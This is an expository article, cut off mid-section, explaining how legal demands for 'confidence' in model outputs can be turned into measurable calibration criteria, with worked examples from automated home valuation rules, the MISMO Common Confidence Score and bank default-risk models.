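# Turning legal demands for model confidence into measurable calibration criteria

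## What "confidence" and "calibration" mean

A calibration criterion is a rule for checking whether the probabilities a model attaches to its outputs match how often those outputs are right. Statisticians have worked on such checks for about 75 years, at first for weather forecasts. Banks, lenders and makers of medical devices now run related checks, often because a regulator expects it. Legal texts, though, usually use the word "confidence". In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires quality controls that "ensure a high level of confidence" in the home values that computer programs estimate for mortgage lenders. Six federal agencies wrote a rule to carry this out, published in the Federal Register as *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024). It repeats the phrase and leaves each institution to design its own controls.

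An engineer at a lender who has to build those controls could document how the company tests the program and let an auditor read the file. She could measure the program's error on past sales and report how precise that measurement is. She could also put a number, or a word such as "high", next to each valuation. Each of these is what some profession means by "confidence", and a program can do well on one and badly on another.

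### Four things called confidence

Lawyers and auditors mostly use "confidence" to mean assurance, which is justified trust in a system and in the controls around it. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, uses an international standard's definition of assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. According to an accompanying note, assurance is relative to specific claims and comes from methods that generate credible evidence. An auditor has assurance in this sense when she reads a credit model's validation reports, checks who can change its code, and concludes that the bank's claims about the model hold. Her conclusion may rest on many numbers, but it is not a number itself and does not apply to any single output.

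Statisticians use "confidence" more narrowly in the term "confidence interval", which is a range that expresses the sampling uncertainty of a measured quantity. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that picks one option from a list the caller supplies, on 1,000 short user requests in Portuguese. It picked correctly 94.7% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 93.1% to 95.9%. If the test were repeated on many samples, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true accuracy. The 95% does not measure how certain the model is of its answers. A larger test would narrow the interval without improving the model.

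A confidence score is a number that a model attaches to one output, such as the 0.97 in "billing, 0.97" when software routes a customer message to a department. The score may not be a probability. Brom and Weigang found that the products they studied used three different formulas to calculate confidence. Suppose a model assigns four departments probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%.

- The largest probability is 0.70.
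- A rescaled version, (k × largest − 1) / (k − 1) for k options, starts from zero when all options are equally likely. Here it is 0.60.
- A version built on entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, is 1 − H / log k, where H is the entropy. Here it is 0.32.

So one output has a "confidence" of 0.70, 0.60 or 0.32, depending on the vendor. A rule such as "act alone above 0.65" would allow the first but not the other two. Only the first is meant to be the chance that the chosen option is right, so it makes sense to ask about calibration only for that one.

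Language models can also write their confidence into the answer, as a number ("90% sure") or a phrase ("very likely"). This is stated confidence. A phrase can be checked against frequencies only once someone has specified which frequencies it covers. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, allows developers to report confidence as low, medium or high. It notes that the usual calibration measure can be adapted to such labels if they correspond to probability intervals. Otherwise the assessor usually needs a custom scheme, documented in detail.

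### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. The formal version, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write for a classifier, is:

P(correct | stated p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

A model is calibrated if, among all the outputs it gives probability p, the share that are right is p. For example, about 80 of 100 predictions at 0.8 should be right.

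Calibration is defined for groups of outputs, not single ones. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the simplest case. A single output with a confidence of 0.7 is either right, which makes the number 0.3 too low, or wrong, which makes it 0.7 too high. Ten outputs at 0.7 are perfectly calibrated if seven of them are right. A customer therefore can't use calibration to guarantee that a particular answer is correct, only to learn how often similar answers have been right.

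Accuracy is the share of outputs that are right. A model that is right 30% of the time and assigns 30% confidence to every output has low accuracy but perfect calibration. A model that is right 95% of the time is still miscalibrated if it assigns 99.9% confidence to every output.

Discrimination is how well the scores separate right outputs from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their values.

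Calibration and discrimination are logically independent. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) shows this with two outputs, one right and one wrong. If both have a confidence of 50%, the model is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish the right output from the wrong one. If the right output has a confidence of, for example, 99% and the wrong one 90%, the scores rank the outputs perfectly but are far too high.

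The first of these cases can occur with any number of outputs. A model that is right 81% of the time can attach 81% confidence to every output. It is then calibrated by definition, because all its outputs form a single group that is right exactly as often as stated. But these scores don't help a reviewer find the most doubtful fifth of the outputs to check. Such a model would still meet any legal requirement that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, if nothing more is required.

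### Two scores, worked on ten outputs

Here are ten invented outputs from a model that attaches a probability to each. Seven are right.

| Output | Stated probability | Right? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | yes | 0.0025 |
| B | 0.95 | yes | 0.0025 |
| C | 0.85 | yes | 0.0225 |
| D | 0.85 | no | 0.7225 |
| E | 0.75 | yes | 0.0625 |
| F | 0.75 | yes | 0.0625 |
| G | 0.65 | no | 0.4225 |
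| H | 0.55 | yes | 0.2025 |
| I | 0.45 | yes | 0.3025 |
| J | 0.25 | no | 0.0625 |

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

The last column adds up to 1.865, so the Brier score is 0.187 (lower is better). A model that assigned 50% confidence to every output would score 0.25, and one that assigned 70% to all ten would score 0.21. The model in the table does only slightly better than both, and output D accounts for well over a third of its total.

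(Some authors, Brom and Weigang among them, sum the squared differences over all the options instead of looking only at the chosen one. On a yes-or-no question that exactly doubles the score, so a limit of "0.2" means little until someone has written down the formula.)

The Brier score has a property that matters a good deal once a regulator attaches consequences to it: it is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that stating the true probability is the only way to get the best expected score. If an output has a true chance q of being right and the model states p, the expected squared difference is

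q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The model can't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. A vendor who inflates or deflates the probabilities can therefore expect a worse score. Brom and Weigang caution that training a model on a proper score rewards honest probabilities during training but guarantees nothing about the trained model on new data, so someone still has to measure its calibration.

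Expected calibration error takes a more literal approach to the definition of calibration. Since few outputs share exactly the same probability, the evaluator sorts them into bins, compares the average stated probability in each bin with the share that is right, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size:

ECE = Σ (outputs in bin / n) × |share right in bin − average stated probability in bin|

With two bins, split at 0.5, the lower bin holds I and J. Their average stated probability is 0.35 and one of the two is right, so the gap is 0.15. The upper bin holds the other eight. Their average is 0.7875 and six are right, so the gap is 0.0375. Weighting the gaps by each bin's share of the total, 0.2 and 0.8, and adding them gives an expected calibration error of 0.06.

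Nothing in the definition of calibration dictates two bins, however, and the same ten outputs give very different results with other choices.

| Equal-width bins | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.32 |

With a single bin, the model looks perfectly calibrated because its average stated probability and its accuracy are both exactly 0.70. With ten bins, it looks badly calibrated, but both results are misleading. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) describes the two errors. Wide bins let overconfidence and underconfidence cancel, so binning can only make the true calibration error look smaller. Narrow bins contain so few predictions that the result depends largely on chance. Even a perfectly calibrated model with these ten stated probabilities would, on average, show an expected calibration error of about 0.30 with ten bins,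 so nearly all of the 0.32 in the last row could be noise.

Real evaluations use thousands of outputs rather than ten, but the choice of bins still affects the result. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) cites a series of studies which found that binned estimates depend heavily on such choices and are also biased. If a contract or regulation sets a ceiling of 0.05 without specifying the bins, whoever runs the test can partly determine the result.

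Expected calibration error is also not a proper scoring rule. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) shows this with a simulated estimator that always gives the same value and gets a perfect expected calibration error despite chance-level discrimination. In the table above, replacing every probability with 0.70 would bring the error to zero for any number of bins, but the Brier score would worsen from 0.187 to 0.21. Near-constant confidence also occurs outside simulations, for instance in a small language model whose stated confidence took only eight distinct values across 10,705 answers.

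That observation comes from Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, who also use an old decomposition that shows what the Brier score mixes together:

Brier score = reliability error − resolution + uncertainty

The reliability error is the calibration gap computed with squared instead of absolute differences. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy, so it increases with better discrimination. Uncertainty is accuracy × (1 − accuracy) and is the same for every scoring method applied to the same outputs. For the ten outputs, grouped by identical stated probability, the sum is 0.1365 − 0.16 + 0.21 = 0.1865.

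Very different models can have the same Brier score because the first two terms can offset each other. Alves and Vermeersch trained a small classifier to read a language model's internal state and predict whether its answer was right. The classifier scored 0.16, the same as a constant prediction set to the average accuracy. The constant had no calibration error and no resolution, while the classifier had a lot of both and an AUROC of 0.88. A simple rescaling of the classifier's scores, fitted to known outcomes, lowered its Brier score to 0.09. Such rescaling cannot help the constant, because it preserves the order of the scores and the constant gives every answer the same score. Miscalibration is therefore easier to fix than poor discrimination, and anyone who wants a model that can flag its own doubtful outputs should assess discrimination separately.

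### Averages that hide groups

Suppose a program answers one question about each of 200 contracts and states 80% confidence in every answer. Of its answers, 95 of the 100 about English contracts are right, and 65 of the 100 about Polish contracts are. In total, 160 of the 200 answers are right, or 80%, so every measure described so far would show perfect calibration. But a client with Polish contracts who relies on the 80% faces an error rate of 35% instead of 20%. Underconfidence on the English contracts and overconfidence on the Polish ones cancel out within a single stated probability, so only splitting the data by language would reveal this, not using finer bins.

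Brom and Weigang measured a case like this. One open model, tested on the Portuguese requests after its probabilities were corrected, had an expected calibration error of 0.045 overall but 0.312 on requests about dates and times. The median across request types was 0.142. They note that part of the difference comes from the measure's upward bias in small groups, which also produced the 0.32 above, but that bias alone is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference. In their catalogue, Poretschkin and colleagues describe a system for detecting people that meets its overall quality requirement but is overconfident about people in bright clothes. They suggest naming such groups and testing them specifically.

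Calibration results for subgroups are noisier than the overall result because each subgroup has fewer outputs. A regulator who demands calibration in fifty subgroups will see some failures by chance.

### From a gap to a pass or a fail

A gap between stated and observed rates can always come from either a miscalibrated model or an unlucky sample. To decide between them, a significance test assumes that the model is calibrated, computes how probable a gap at least as large as the observed one would then be (the p-value), and rejects the assumption if that probability is below a conventional threshold, usually 0.05. If a model states 80% confidence in each of 20 outputs and 14 are right, a gap this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time, so the model passes. With 100 outputs and 70 right, the gap is still ten points, but the probability is between 1% and 2%, so the model fails.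 With 10,000 outputs and 79% right, it also fails, even though a one-point gap may not matter in practice. Lane remarks that a big enough sample will inevitably lead to rejection, because no real model is perfectly calibrated.

A pass can therefore mean that the model is good or that the test was small, so a company could improve its chances of passing by testing on little data. The sample needed to detect an average gap grows with the inverse square of the gap, according to *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (2026), so detecting a gap half as large requires four times as many outputs. Subtler faults require even more data. In a simulation in *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025), a test on 50,000 cases detected a small miscalibration only about 60% of the time.

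Requiring evidence that the model is good enough would remove that incentive. Brom and Weigang calculate how many test outputs this takes for a rule that lets software act alone on outputs above some score, provided it is 95% credible that their accuracy exceeds a target. Even with no errors in the test, the rule needs at least 58 such outputs for a target of 95%, and 298 for a target of 99%. When they instead set the cut-off from the observed accuracy, with no margin for chance, it fell short of the promised accuracy more often than the 5% they tolerated in 147 of 190 evaluations.

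The wording of a calibration claim can also decide whether a product meets it. Jev's vendor writes that outcomes with probability 1.0 should occur 100% of the time. In the Portuguese test, 724 of 728 answers at 1.00 were right, with a confidence interval from 98.60% to 99.85%. Taken literally, the claim fails, because four answers were wrong. But the product rounds to two decimals, so a reported 1.00 can mean any probability from 0.995 up, and the result is compatible with calibration if the claim is read that way.

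### The six parts of a criterion

A demand for confidence becomes testable once someone has settled six things. The right-hand column gives an invented example for a law firm whose program checks contracts for a termination clause.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What the probability is a probability of | The program's yes-or-no answer is right |
| Reference truth | What an output is checked against | A reading on which two lawyers agree |
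| Population | Which outputs count | A random sample of last year's supply contracts, English and Polish separately |
| Statistic | What the tester computes | The share right among answers given 90% or more |
| Pass mark | The value that suffices | The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is at least 90% |
| Consequence | What follows from a failure | Lawyers read every contract until the program passes |

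Poretschkin and colleagues ask developers to choose at least one metric (the statistic) and a target interval for it (the pass mark), and to justify both for the application. Their catalogue sets no universal thresholds because a value suitable for one use would be too low or too strict for another. The remaining parts can change the verdict as much as the statistic and the pass mark.

Calibration depends on the reference truth. Alves and Vermeersch found that their classifier's scores were too low, partly because each training question had a single accepted answer while the test questions had several. The grader therefore marked more answers right in the test, for a reason unrelated to the language model. The population matters at least as much. Brom and Weigang chose a cut-off for Jev on English requests and promised 95% accuracy above it, but the promise held in only 8 of 51 other language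 versions of the same task.

The criterion should include the consequence because it determines a sensible pass mark. If a wrong automatic action costs ten times as much as a human review, acting without review minimizes expected cost only when confidence is above 90%, which is one minus the review cost divided by the error cost. If the error costs a hundred times as much, the threshold rises to 99%. The formula gives the wrong threshold if the probabilities are miscalibrated. A statistician can't supply the costs, and Brom and Weigang leave them to whoever is accountable for the process. Where a law demands the confidence, that may be the regulator.

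## Home valuation: from "a high level of confidence" to a probability of being within 10%

An automated valuation model (AVM) is a program that estimates what a home is worth, largely from recent nearby sales and the property's features. The home secures the mortgage, so the lender sells it if the borrower stops paying. If the valuation was too high, the sale may not cover the debt. Section 1125, which the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added to an older banking statute, calls for quality control standards meant to ensure "a high level of confidence" in these estimates. The standards are also meant to protect against the manipulation of data, seek to avoid conflicts of interest, and require random sample testing and reviews.

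Congress left six agencies to write the standards: three bank regulators, the credit union regulator, the consumer finance bureau and the agency that oversees the mortgage buyers Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. They published a proposal in June 2023, received about 50 comments, and issued the final rule in August 2024. It took effect on October 1, 2025, fifteen years after the Act. The rule adds a fifth aim, compliance with nondiscrimination laws, and otherwise keeps the statute's wording. It applies to lenders and the companies that package mortgages into securities, but not to the vendors who sell the models. It covers decisions to grant or change a mortgage, but not the monitoring of existing loans or an appraiser's own use of an AVM.

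The rule defines "dwelling", "mortgage" and "control systems", but not "confidence" or how much of it is "high". Because the rule requires lenders to adopt "policies, practices, procedures, and control systems", "a high level of confidence" comes closest to assurance, the legal sense of "confidence". The rule also requires random sample testing, but doesn't specify what the lender should measure or what result is good enough.

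### Requests for a standard score

Most commenters were content with a rule without numbers. Of the minority who weren't, one asked for binding standards on testing, validation and confidence, another asked for standardized confidence scores and report formats, and a third thought the industry itself should work out a consistent approach to scores.

Kennedy (2023), whose company AVMetrics tests AVMs for lenders, told the agencies that most lenders can't seriously review the quality of even the models they use, because the models are opaque and testing takes a lot of data. He proposed a "Universal Confidence Score" based on how often a model's valuations fall within 10% of the sale price. A third party might certify a model for a low-risk use only where its score exceeded 70, and for a more consequential use only where it exceeded 80.

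The agencies refused to prescribe any of this. They argued that lenders differ in size, business model and risk, and that a detailed rule would become "unmanageable over time" as the technology changed. They also said that the statute didn't require uniformity, which could interfere with appropriate uses of AVMs. They pointed to existing guidance, including model risk guidance that regulators have since replaced.

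These are good reasons not to dictate how a vendor builds a model or how a small credit union organizes its controls. They are weaker reasons to reject a common definition of the score, since two vendors can build different models and still report the same quantity. The agencies could reply that any single quantity suits some uses better than others, which is true of the 10% band. They did acknowledge that standard-setting organizations and outside testing bodies "could be beneficial to effective compliance".

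Small lenders asked for an exemption or a safe harbor, meaning a defined step that would count as compliance, but got neither. A lender can't rely solely on what a vendor reports about its own testing. The lender needs an adequate way to judge whether the vendor's tests suffice, though it doesn't necessarily have to run its own.

### What the vendors' scores meant

The forecast standard deviation (FSD), one of three measures common in the trade, is a model's estimate of the typical percentage error of one valuation. *Metrics Matter*, a 2005 trade article by Gordon, a modeling director at Freddie Mac, explains the FSD by the share of sale prices that should fall within a given range of the model's values. If the FSD is 10%, about 68% of sale prices should fall within 10% of the model's values, about 80% within 12.8%, and about 95% within 20%. These percentages assume that the errors follow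 a normal distribution (a bell curve).

The other two measures describe a batch of valuations after the fact. Clear Capital's *AVM Testing*, a vendor's glossary, defines P10 as the percentage of valuations within 10% of a benchmark such as the sale price. The hit rate is the share of requested addresses for which the model returns a value at all. P10 is in use well beyond the United States. In Australia, Martin (2026), in *Digital valuations rival full inspections on accuracy*, reports data from the vendor Cotality on 1.17 million lending records, in which AVMs came within 10% of the benchmark about as often as full inspections did. (If lenders send the awkward homes for inspection, the two groups aren't alike, and the comparison flatters the AVMs.)

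Lenders saw a vendor's own confidence score next to a valuation rather than any of these measures. *MISMO Launches Confidence Score Standard for AVMs* (Dohnert, 2025) gives the example of one property that receives a "92" from one provider, a "B" from another and "High" from a third. RPR's *What are RVM® and AVM estimated values?* describes a scale from zero to five stars.

Some scores were at least a fixed function of the FSD. The vendor HouseCanary explains on a help page that it calculates its confidence score by subtracting the FSD from one. An FSD of 12% therefore gives a confidence score of 88%, which is not a probability, although it looks like one.

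The documentation for Realist, a property data service, shows how easily such numbers get mixed up. Realist's scores run from 60 to 100 and indicate how likely the underlying data are to be "reliable and useful". In the documentation's example, a home is valued at $100,000 with a score of 80 and an FSD of 82, which is said to mean an 80% probability that the value is right to within 18%. The 82 makes sense only as 100 minus the FSD, and if the FSD is 18%, normally distributed errors would put about 68% of sale prices within 18% of the estimate, not 80%.

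Converting everything back to FSD wouldn't have solved the problem either. Clear Capital notes that the industry has no standard way to produce an FSD, so an FSD of 7% can imply very different accuracy depending on the vendor.

### The Common Confidence Score

The Mortgage Industry Standards Maintenance Organization (MISMO), which writes data standards for the US mortgage business, took up the task the agencies had declined. A panel that included most of the large AVM companies met 40 times over a year. Jonathan Kearns, a vice president at MISMO, told Dohnert that the 2024 rule was the "catapult" for the work and that the industry wanted to "give the regulator guidance, instead of the regulator giving us guidance".

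The result is the Common Confidence Score, which Chrisman Commentary's *Turning Confidence into Clarity* (2026) defines as the probability, expressed as a percentage, that the AVM's value is within 10% of the true market value. The score is close to Kennedy's proposal and differs from P10 only in timing, since it is a forecast for a single home and P10 is a count over past valuations. Kearns objected to FSD as the common measure because he thought its complexity had kept lenders from adopting it.

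Under this definition, confidence in a model's $400,000 estimate is the probability that the home's market value is between about $363,600 and $444,400. The limits aren't $360,000 and $440,000 because the 10% is a percentage of the market value, not of the estimate.

MISMO released a draft of its common confidence score standard for automated valuation models on May 29, 2025, and took comments until June 28 (MISMO, 2025). The standard became a "Candidate Recommendation" that August (MISMO, *Automated Valuation Model Common Confidence Score Standard and Guidance*, 2025). On April 21, 2026, MISMO announced that the standard had reached Recommendation status, the final step, and named six companies that had implemented it: Clear Capital, Consolidated Analytics, Cotality, ICE, Quantarium and Veros (MISMO, 2026).

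How closely a vendor's scores must match reality is less clear. When MISMO (2025) published the draft in May 2025, separate standards on accuracy and fairness testing were still in development and planned for later that year. In its August 2025 release, MISMO (2025) listed a "standardized testing framework" among the standard's benefits. The April 2026 announcement doesn't specify a sample size, a tolerance or how often a vendor must repeat a test.

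### Converting the old scores

If a model's errors are normal and average out to zero, its FSD determines the common score:

common score = P(error within ±10%) = 2Φ(10 / FSD) − 1

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the FSD is in percent. With an FSD of 8%, the 10% limit is 1.25 standard deviations from the mean, and 79% of a normal distribution lies within that distance. The table compares the result with HouseCanary's score and labels (high above 85, medium from 70 to 85) and with the labels Freddie Mac used in 2005 (high up to an FSD of 13%, medium up to 20%).

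| FSD | One minus FSD | Common score | HouseCanary label | Freddie Mac label, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 95 | High | High |
| 8% | 92 | 79 | High | High |
| 12% | 88 | 60 | High | High |
| 14% | 86 | 52 | High | Medium |
| 15% | 85 | 50 | Medium | Medium |
| 25% | 75 | 31 | Medium | Low |

The confidence score and the percentage chance of being within 10% of market value agree at 95 but diverge quickly below that. A HouseCanary white paper proposes an FSD below 15%, or a score above 85, among the conditions for relying on an AVM. By the common definition, a valuation that barely passes, with a "high confidence" score of 86, has little more than an even chance of being within 10%, though the typical valuation that passes will have a better chance.

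A lender that switches scales therefore can't keep the same number as its cut-off. Suppose it used to accept everything above 85 on the one-minus-FSD scale. If it now requires 85 on the common scale, it will accept only homes with an FSD below about 7%, and many that used to pass will need an appraisal. To accept the same homes as before, it would have to set the cut-off at about 50, even though that number looks reckless.

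The conversion also assumes that the model's errors average zero and are normally distributed. If a model with 8% scatter runs 5% too high on average, its chance of landing within 10% drops from 79% to 70%. The assumption of normal errors is the bigger problem. Clear Capital found that its own prediction errors aren't normally distributed, and real errors often have heavy tails, meaning more very large misses than a normal distribution would have.

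A hypothetical market illustrates the effect of tails. Nine in ten homes are ordinary, with valuation errors that have a standard deviation of 5%, and one in ten is unusual, with a standard deviation of 20%. The overall standard deviation is √(0.9 × 5² + 0.1 × 20²), or 7.9%.

| | Normal errors | Mixed market |
|---|---|---|
| Overall standard deviation | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Valuations within 10% | 79% | 90% |
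| Off by more than 20% | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Off by more than 30% | 0.015% | 1.3% |

With the same FSD, the mixed market has more valuations inside the 10% band but also far more very large errors. A vendor that used the formula would report a 79% probability of being inside the band when the true probability is 90%.

It could also err in the other direction. HouseCanary describes its FSD as the range that captures about 68% of sale prices, which equals one standard deviation only if errors are normally distributed. In the mixed market, that range is 5.6%, while the standard deviation is 7.9%, and using 5.6% in the formula gives a score of 93. Two vendors with identical valuations could therefore get scores of 79 and 93 without either making an arithmetic error. Counting how often past valuations were within 10%, instead of using the formula, avoids this problem.

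Kennedy's letter describes a method in which the vendor takes all sales in a ZIP code over the last six months and scores the area by the share of valuations within 10% of the sale price. He considers 200 to 300 sales enough for a reliable estimate. With 250 sales and a true share of 80%, chance alone can move the result by about five points either way, so a cut-off at 80 can't reliably distinguish an area at 78 from one at 82.

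A single number for a whole area, like any constant score, also can't identify the doubtful homes. In the mixed market, a vendor could give every home a 90 and be right on average. If it could recognize the unusual tenth, it would give those homes 38 and the rest 95, which is just as well calibrated and lowers the Brier score from 0.092 to 0.063. Kennedy suggests subdividing by property type or size, as long as the samples don't get too small.

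A vendor could also decline to value the unusual homes. Its P10 would then rise from 90% to 95%, but its hit rate would fall to 90%. Clear Capital thinks models should often withhold a value when they have little information, and this may well be the better product for the lender. But comparing two vendors' P10 figures means little unless both valued the same homes.

### Testing the scores

A lender can check the common score as it would any probability, by grouping valuations by score and counting how many in each group fall within 10% of the sale price. In an invented example, a lender collects valuations and scores for 2,000 homes shortly before they sell, then compares each valuation with the sale price.

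| Score | Homes | Average score | Within 10% of sale price | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 600 | 94 | 93% | 90.7–94.8% |
| 80–89 | 700 | 85 | 82% | 79.0–84.7% |
| 70–79 | 400 | 75 | 68% | 63.3–72.4% |
| 60–69 | 200 | 65 | 59% | 52.1–65.6% |
| Below 60 | 100 | 50 | 46% | 36.6–55.7% |

The scores rank the groups correctly, so they are informative, but they are too high in every group, by 3.6 points on average. In the second and third rows, the average score lies outside the confidence interval, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The gap in the fourth row is six points, twice that in the second, but chance could explain it because the row covers only 200 homes.

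The lender's response should depend on its policy. If it skips the appraisal for every home with a score of 80 or more, 87% of those valuations are within 10%, compared with the 89% implied by the scores. The lender might accept that difference. The third row should concern it more if it plans to lower the cut-off to 70. Kennedy's remedy is for the vendor to scale the scores down and test again, repeating this if necessary.

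The intervals assume that each home is an independent trial, which isn't quite true. When prices in a region drop suddenly, many valuations there are too high at the same time, so a test from one calm quarter can seem more conclusive than it is.

Gordon described an older version of this test for the FSD. The lender draws a band of one FSD on either side of each valuation, which might be 10% for one home and 15% for another, and counts how many sale prices fall inside, which should be about 68%. He suggests repeating the count with bands of 1.28 and 1.65 FSDs, which should contain 80% and 90% of sale prices. The test is useful because it can combine homes with different FSDs in a single count.

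At one point, though, Gordon has the lender check that the share is *at least* 68%, which lets a model pass by overstating its error. A model whose errors have a standard deviation of 8% could report an FSD of 15% for every home. About 94% of sale prices would then fall inside the band, and the model would pass with an FSD nearly twice as large as it should be. A calibration test has to fail models that overstate their error as well as those that understate it, because an overcautious score makes the lender pay for appraisals it doesn't need.

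### Only homes that sell can be checked

The common score refers to the true market value, which nobody observes. The test uses the sale price instead, so it covers only homes that sell. Many of the loans for which lenders use AVMs involve no sale, because the owner is refinancing or borrowing against the home. Applying the test's results to these loans assumes that the model does equally well on homes that aren't for sale.

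In *A Lender's Guide to the Top 3 AVM Testing Methods*, Ulch lists the benchmarks in use as the sale price, the contract price in a purchase appraisal, and the appraised value in a refinancing. Refinancing appraisals at least cover homes whose owners aren't selling. But an appraisal is itself an estimate, and Gordon warned that lenders who test against appraisals should expect a looser fit, with the model's values on average a bit below the appraisers'.

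Testing against sale prices raises a different problem. If the sale is already in the public records when the model runs, the model may simply return the recorded price. Gordon's solution was to test only on sales in progress or so recent (within the last 30 days, say) that the records didn't contain them yet. AVMetrics runs what it calls blind tests. According to Kennedy, it sends vendors 750,000 to 1.2 million addresses a quarter without the prices, and each vendor has 48 hours to return its values. Cotality says its tests are also blind, in that the model has no access to sales activity on the home being valued.

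Hiding the sale price isn't enough, because a home for sale usually has a list price, and list prices tend to be close to sale prices. If a home listed at $410,000 sells for $400,000, a model that copies the list price will be off by only 2.5%. But when an owner who hasn't listed the home applies to refinance, the model has no list price to copy. AVMetrics introduced a method that keeps the model from anchoring on the list price, and Kennedy reports that most vendors now consider it fairer. A research paper that Veros (2025) announced compares tests on purchases, tests on refinance appraisals and tests on values from before a home is listed. It concludes that the date of the test and the data available to the model affect the reported P10 and hit rate.

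This matters for the common score because the same model could have a higher P10 with list prices than without them. A score of 85 based on the P10 with list prices would be wrong for a refinancing, even if it were perfectly calibrated in the vendor's own test.

In a rural county with few sales, there is little data for estimating home values or for testing the model's estimates. If 40 homes sell in a year and 32 of the valuations are within 10%, the share is 80%, with a confidence interval from 65% to 90%. A lender could pool sales from several such counties to get a larger sample, but the combined result could hide differences between them.

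### No minimum score

Neither the statute nor the rule sets a minimum score for a lender to rely on an AVM. Cotality lets its clients set their own thresholds, and Chrisman Commentary predicts that investors will buy loans "above a certain confidence level". In another submission to the housing regulator, AVMetrics suggested letter grades tied to the size of the loan relative to the home's value. An "A" valuation might support a larger loan, while a "D" might support only a very small one without a different type of valuation.

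Tying the threshold to the loan makes sense, because a valuation 30% too high still leaves the lender covered on a loan for half the home's value, but not on a loan for 95% of it. A 10% band counts every miss the same, whatever its size or direction. Suppose a home is valued at $400,000 and the loan is $320,000. If the market value is $360,000, the valuation is 11% too high and counts as a miss, but the loan is still covered. If the market value is $300,000, that is also one miss, and the lender is $20,000 short before any costs. An undervaluation of 11% is a miss too, though it mainly hurts the borrower.

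A lender that cares about losses therefore needs a measure of extreme errors in addition to P10. *An Exposition of AVM Performance Metrics* (Ecker, Isakson and Kennedy, 2020) discusses several, including a failure rate and a failure magnitude. In the mixed market above, such measures would have revealed the extreme errors that a P10 of 90% did not show.

Appraisers compete with AVMs for some of this work. The Appraisal Institute's *MISMO’s AVM Confidence Score + Upcoming Rent Control Webinar* (2026) tells members that the new score "doesn’t make any AVM more accurate" and only standardizes how vendors communicate confidence. Confidence will still be low in rural areas, in markets with little turnover and for unusual homes. The institute expects that a common scale will make thresholds easier to set and may therefore widen the use of AVMs. It advises members to read a low score as a sign that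 the home "needs a closer look", not as proof that the value is wrong.

The institute also cautions that scores from different vendors aren't interchangeable without an understanding of the context. This caution is in tension with the purpose of the standard, but it is right as long as nobody has tested the scores. Even under a shared definition, scores of 85 from two vendors are comparable only if both vendors' scores are calibrated on the same kind of homes.

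Veros, one of the vendors, makes a similar point. When it announced in 2026 that it had adopted the common score, its chief executive called it "vital" that users keep testing whether a vendor's scores meet MISMO's definition before relying on them in production. Veros now reports the common score alongside its proprietary one. The warning is sound, but it leaves the testing to lenders, most of whom, by Kennedy's account, aren't equipped to do it. A small lender would have to buy the test from a firm such as AVMetrics or find a competent way to review the vendor's own test.

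It is uncertain whether regulators will press them to. In 2025, MISMO described its guidance as "preventive self-regulation" ahead of future enforcement. Kearns acknowledged that the Trump administration's regulators might be stepping back, but expected the industry to want a standard even more if they did. The agencies don't appear to have amended the rule in 2026 or to have brought a public enforcement case under it. Kennedy predicted in 2023 that many lenders would do the absolute minimum to meet the nondiscrimination requirement until someone declared a particular method inadequate. Lenders have the same incentive to do the minimum on "a high level of confidence", and no regulator seems to have declared any lender's level too low so far.

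## Bank risk models: testing predicted defaults and losses against what happened

A mortgage lender can decide how much to rely on a valuation score, but large banks have less freedom with their estimates of default risk, because these help determine how much capital they must hold. Capital is the funding that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. It is also a bank's most expensive funding, so a model that understates risk saves the bank money. Supervisors therefore have a strong reason to compare predicted defaults with actual ones, and in the euro area they have prescribed how to do it.

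### How a default estimate becomes a capital requirement

Under the Basel standards, the international rules on bank capital, a bank can calculate its requirement with its own models if its supervisor approves them. The bank sorts borrowers into rating grades and estimates a probability of default (PD) for each grade, which is the chance that a borrower in that grade defaults within a year. A formula then converts the PD into the capital needed to survive a year so bad that only one in a thousand would be worse. For home mortgages it is:

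capital per euro lent = LGD × [Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) + √0.15 × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √0.85) − PD]

LGD, or "loss given default", is the share of a loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults. Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The 0.15 is an assumed correlation for how strongly the economy moves all borrowers in the same direction.

With an LGD of 20% and a PD of 1%, the bank needs capital equal to about 2% of its mortgages. With a PD of 0.5%, it needs about 1.25%. On a portfolio of €10 billion, the lower estimate reduces the capital the bank needs by roughly €75 million.

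The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation describes good estimates mostly in words. They must be "plausible and intuitive", which is no easier to test than "a high level of confidence". But the regulation also requires banks to compare their estimated probabilities of default with realised default rates, which is a backtest, though it doesn't specify which statistic to use.

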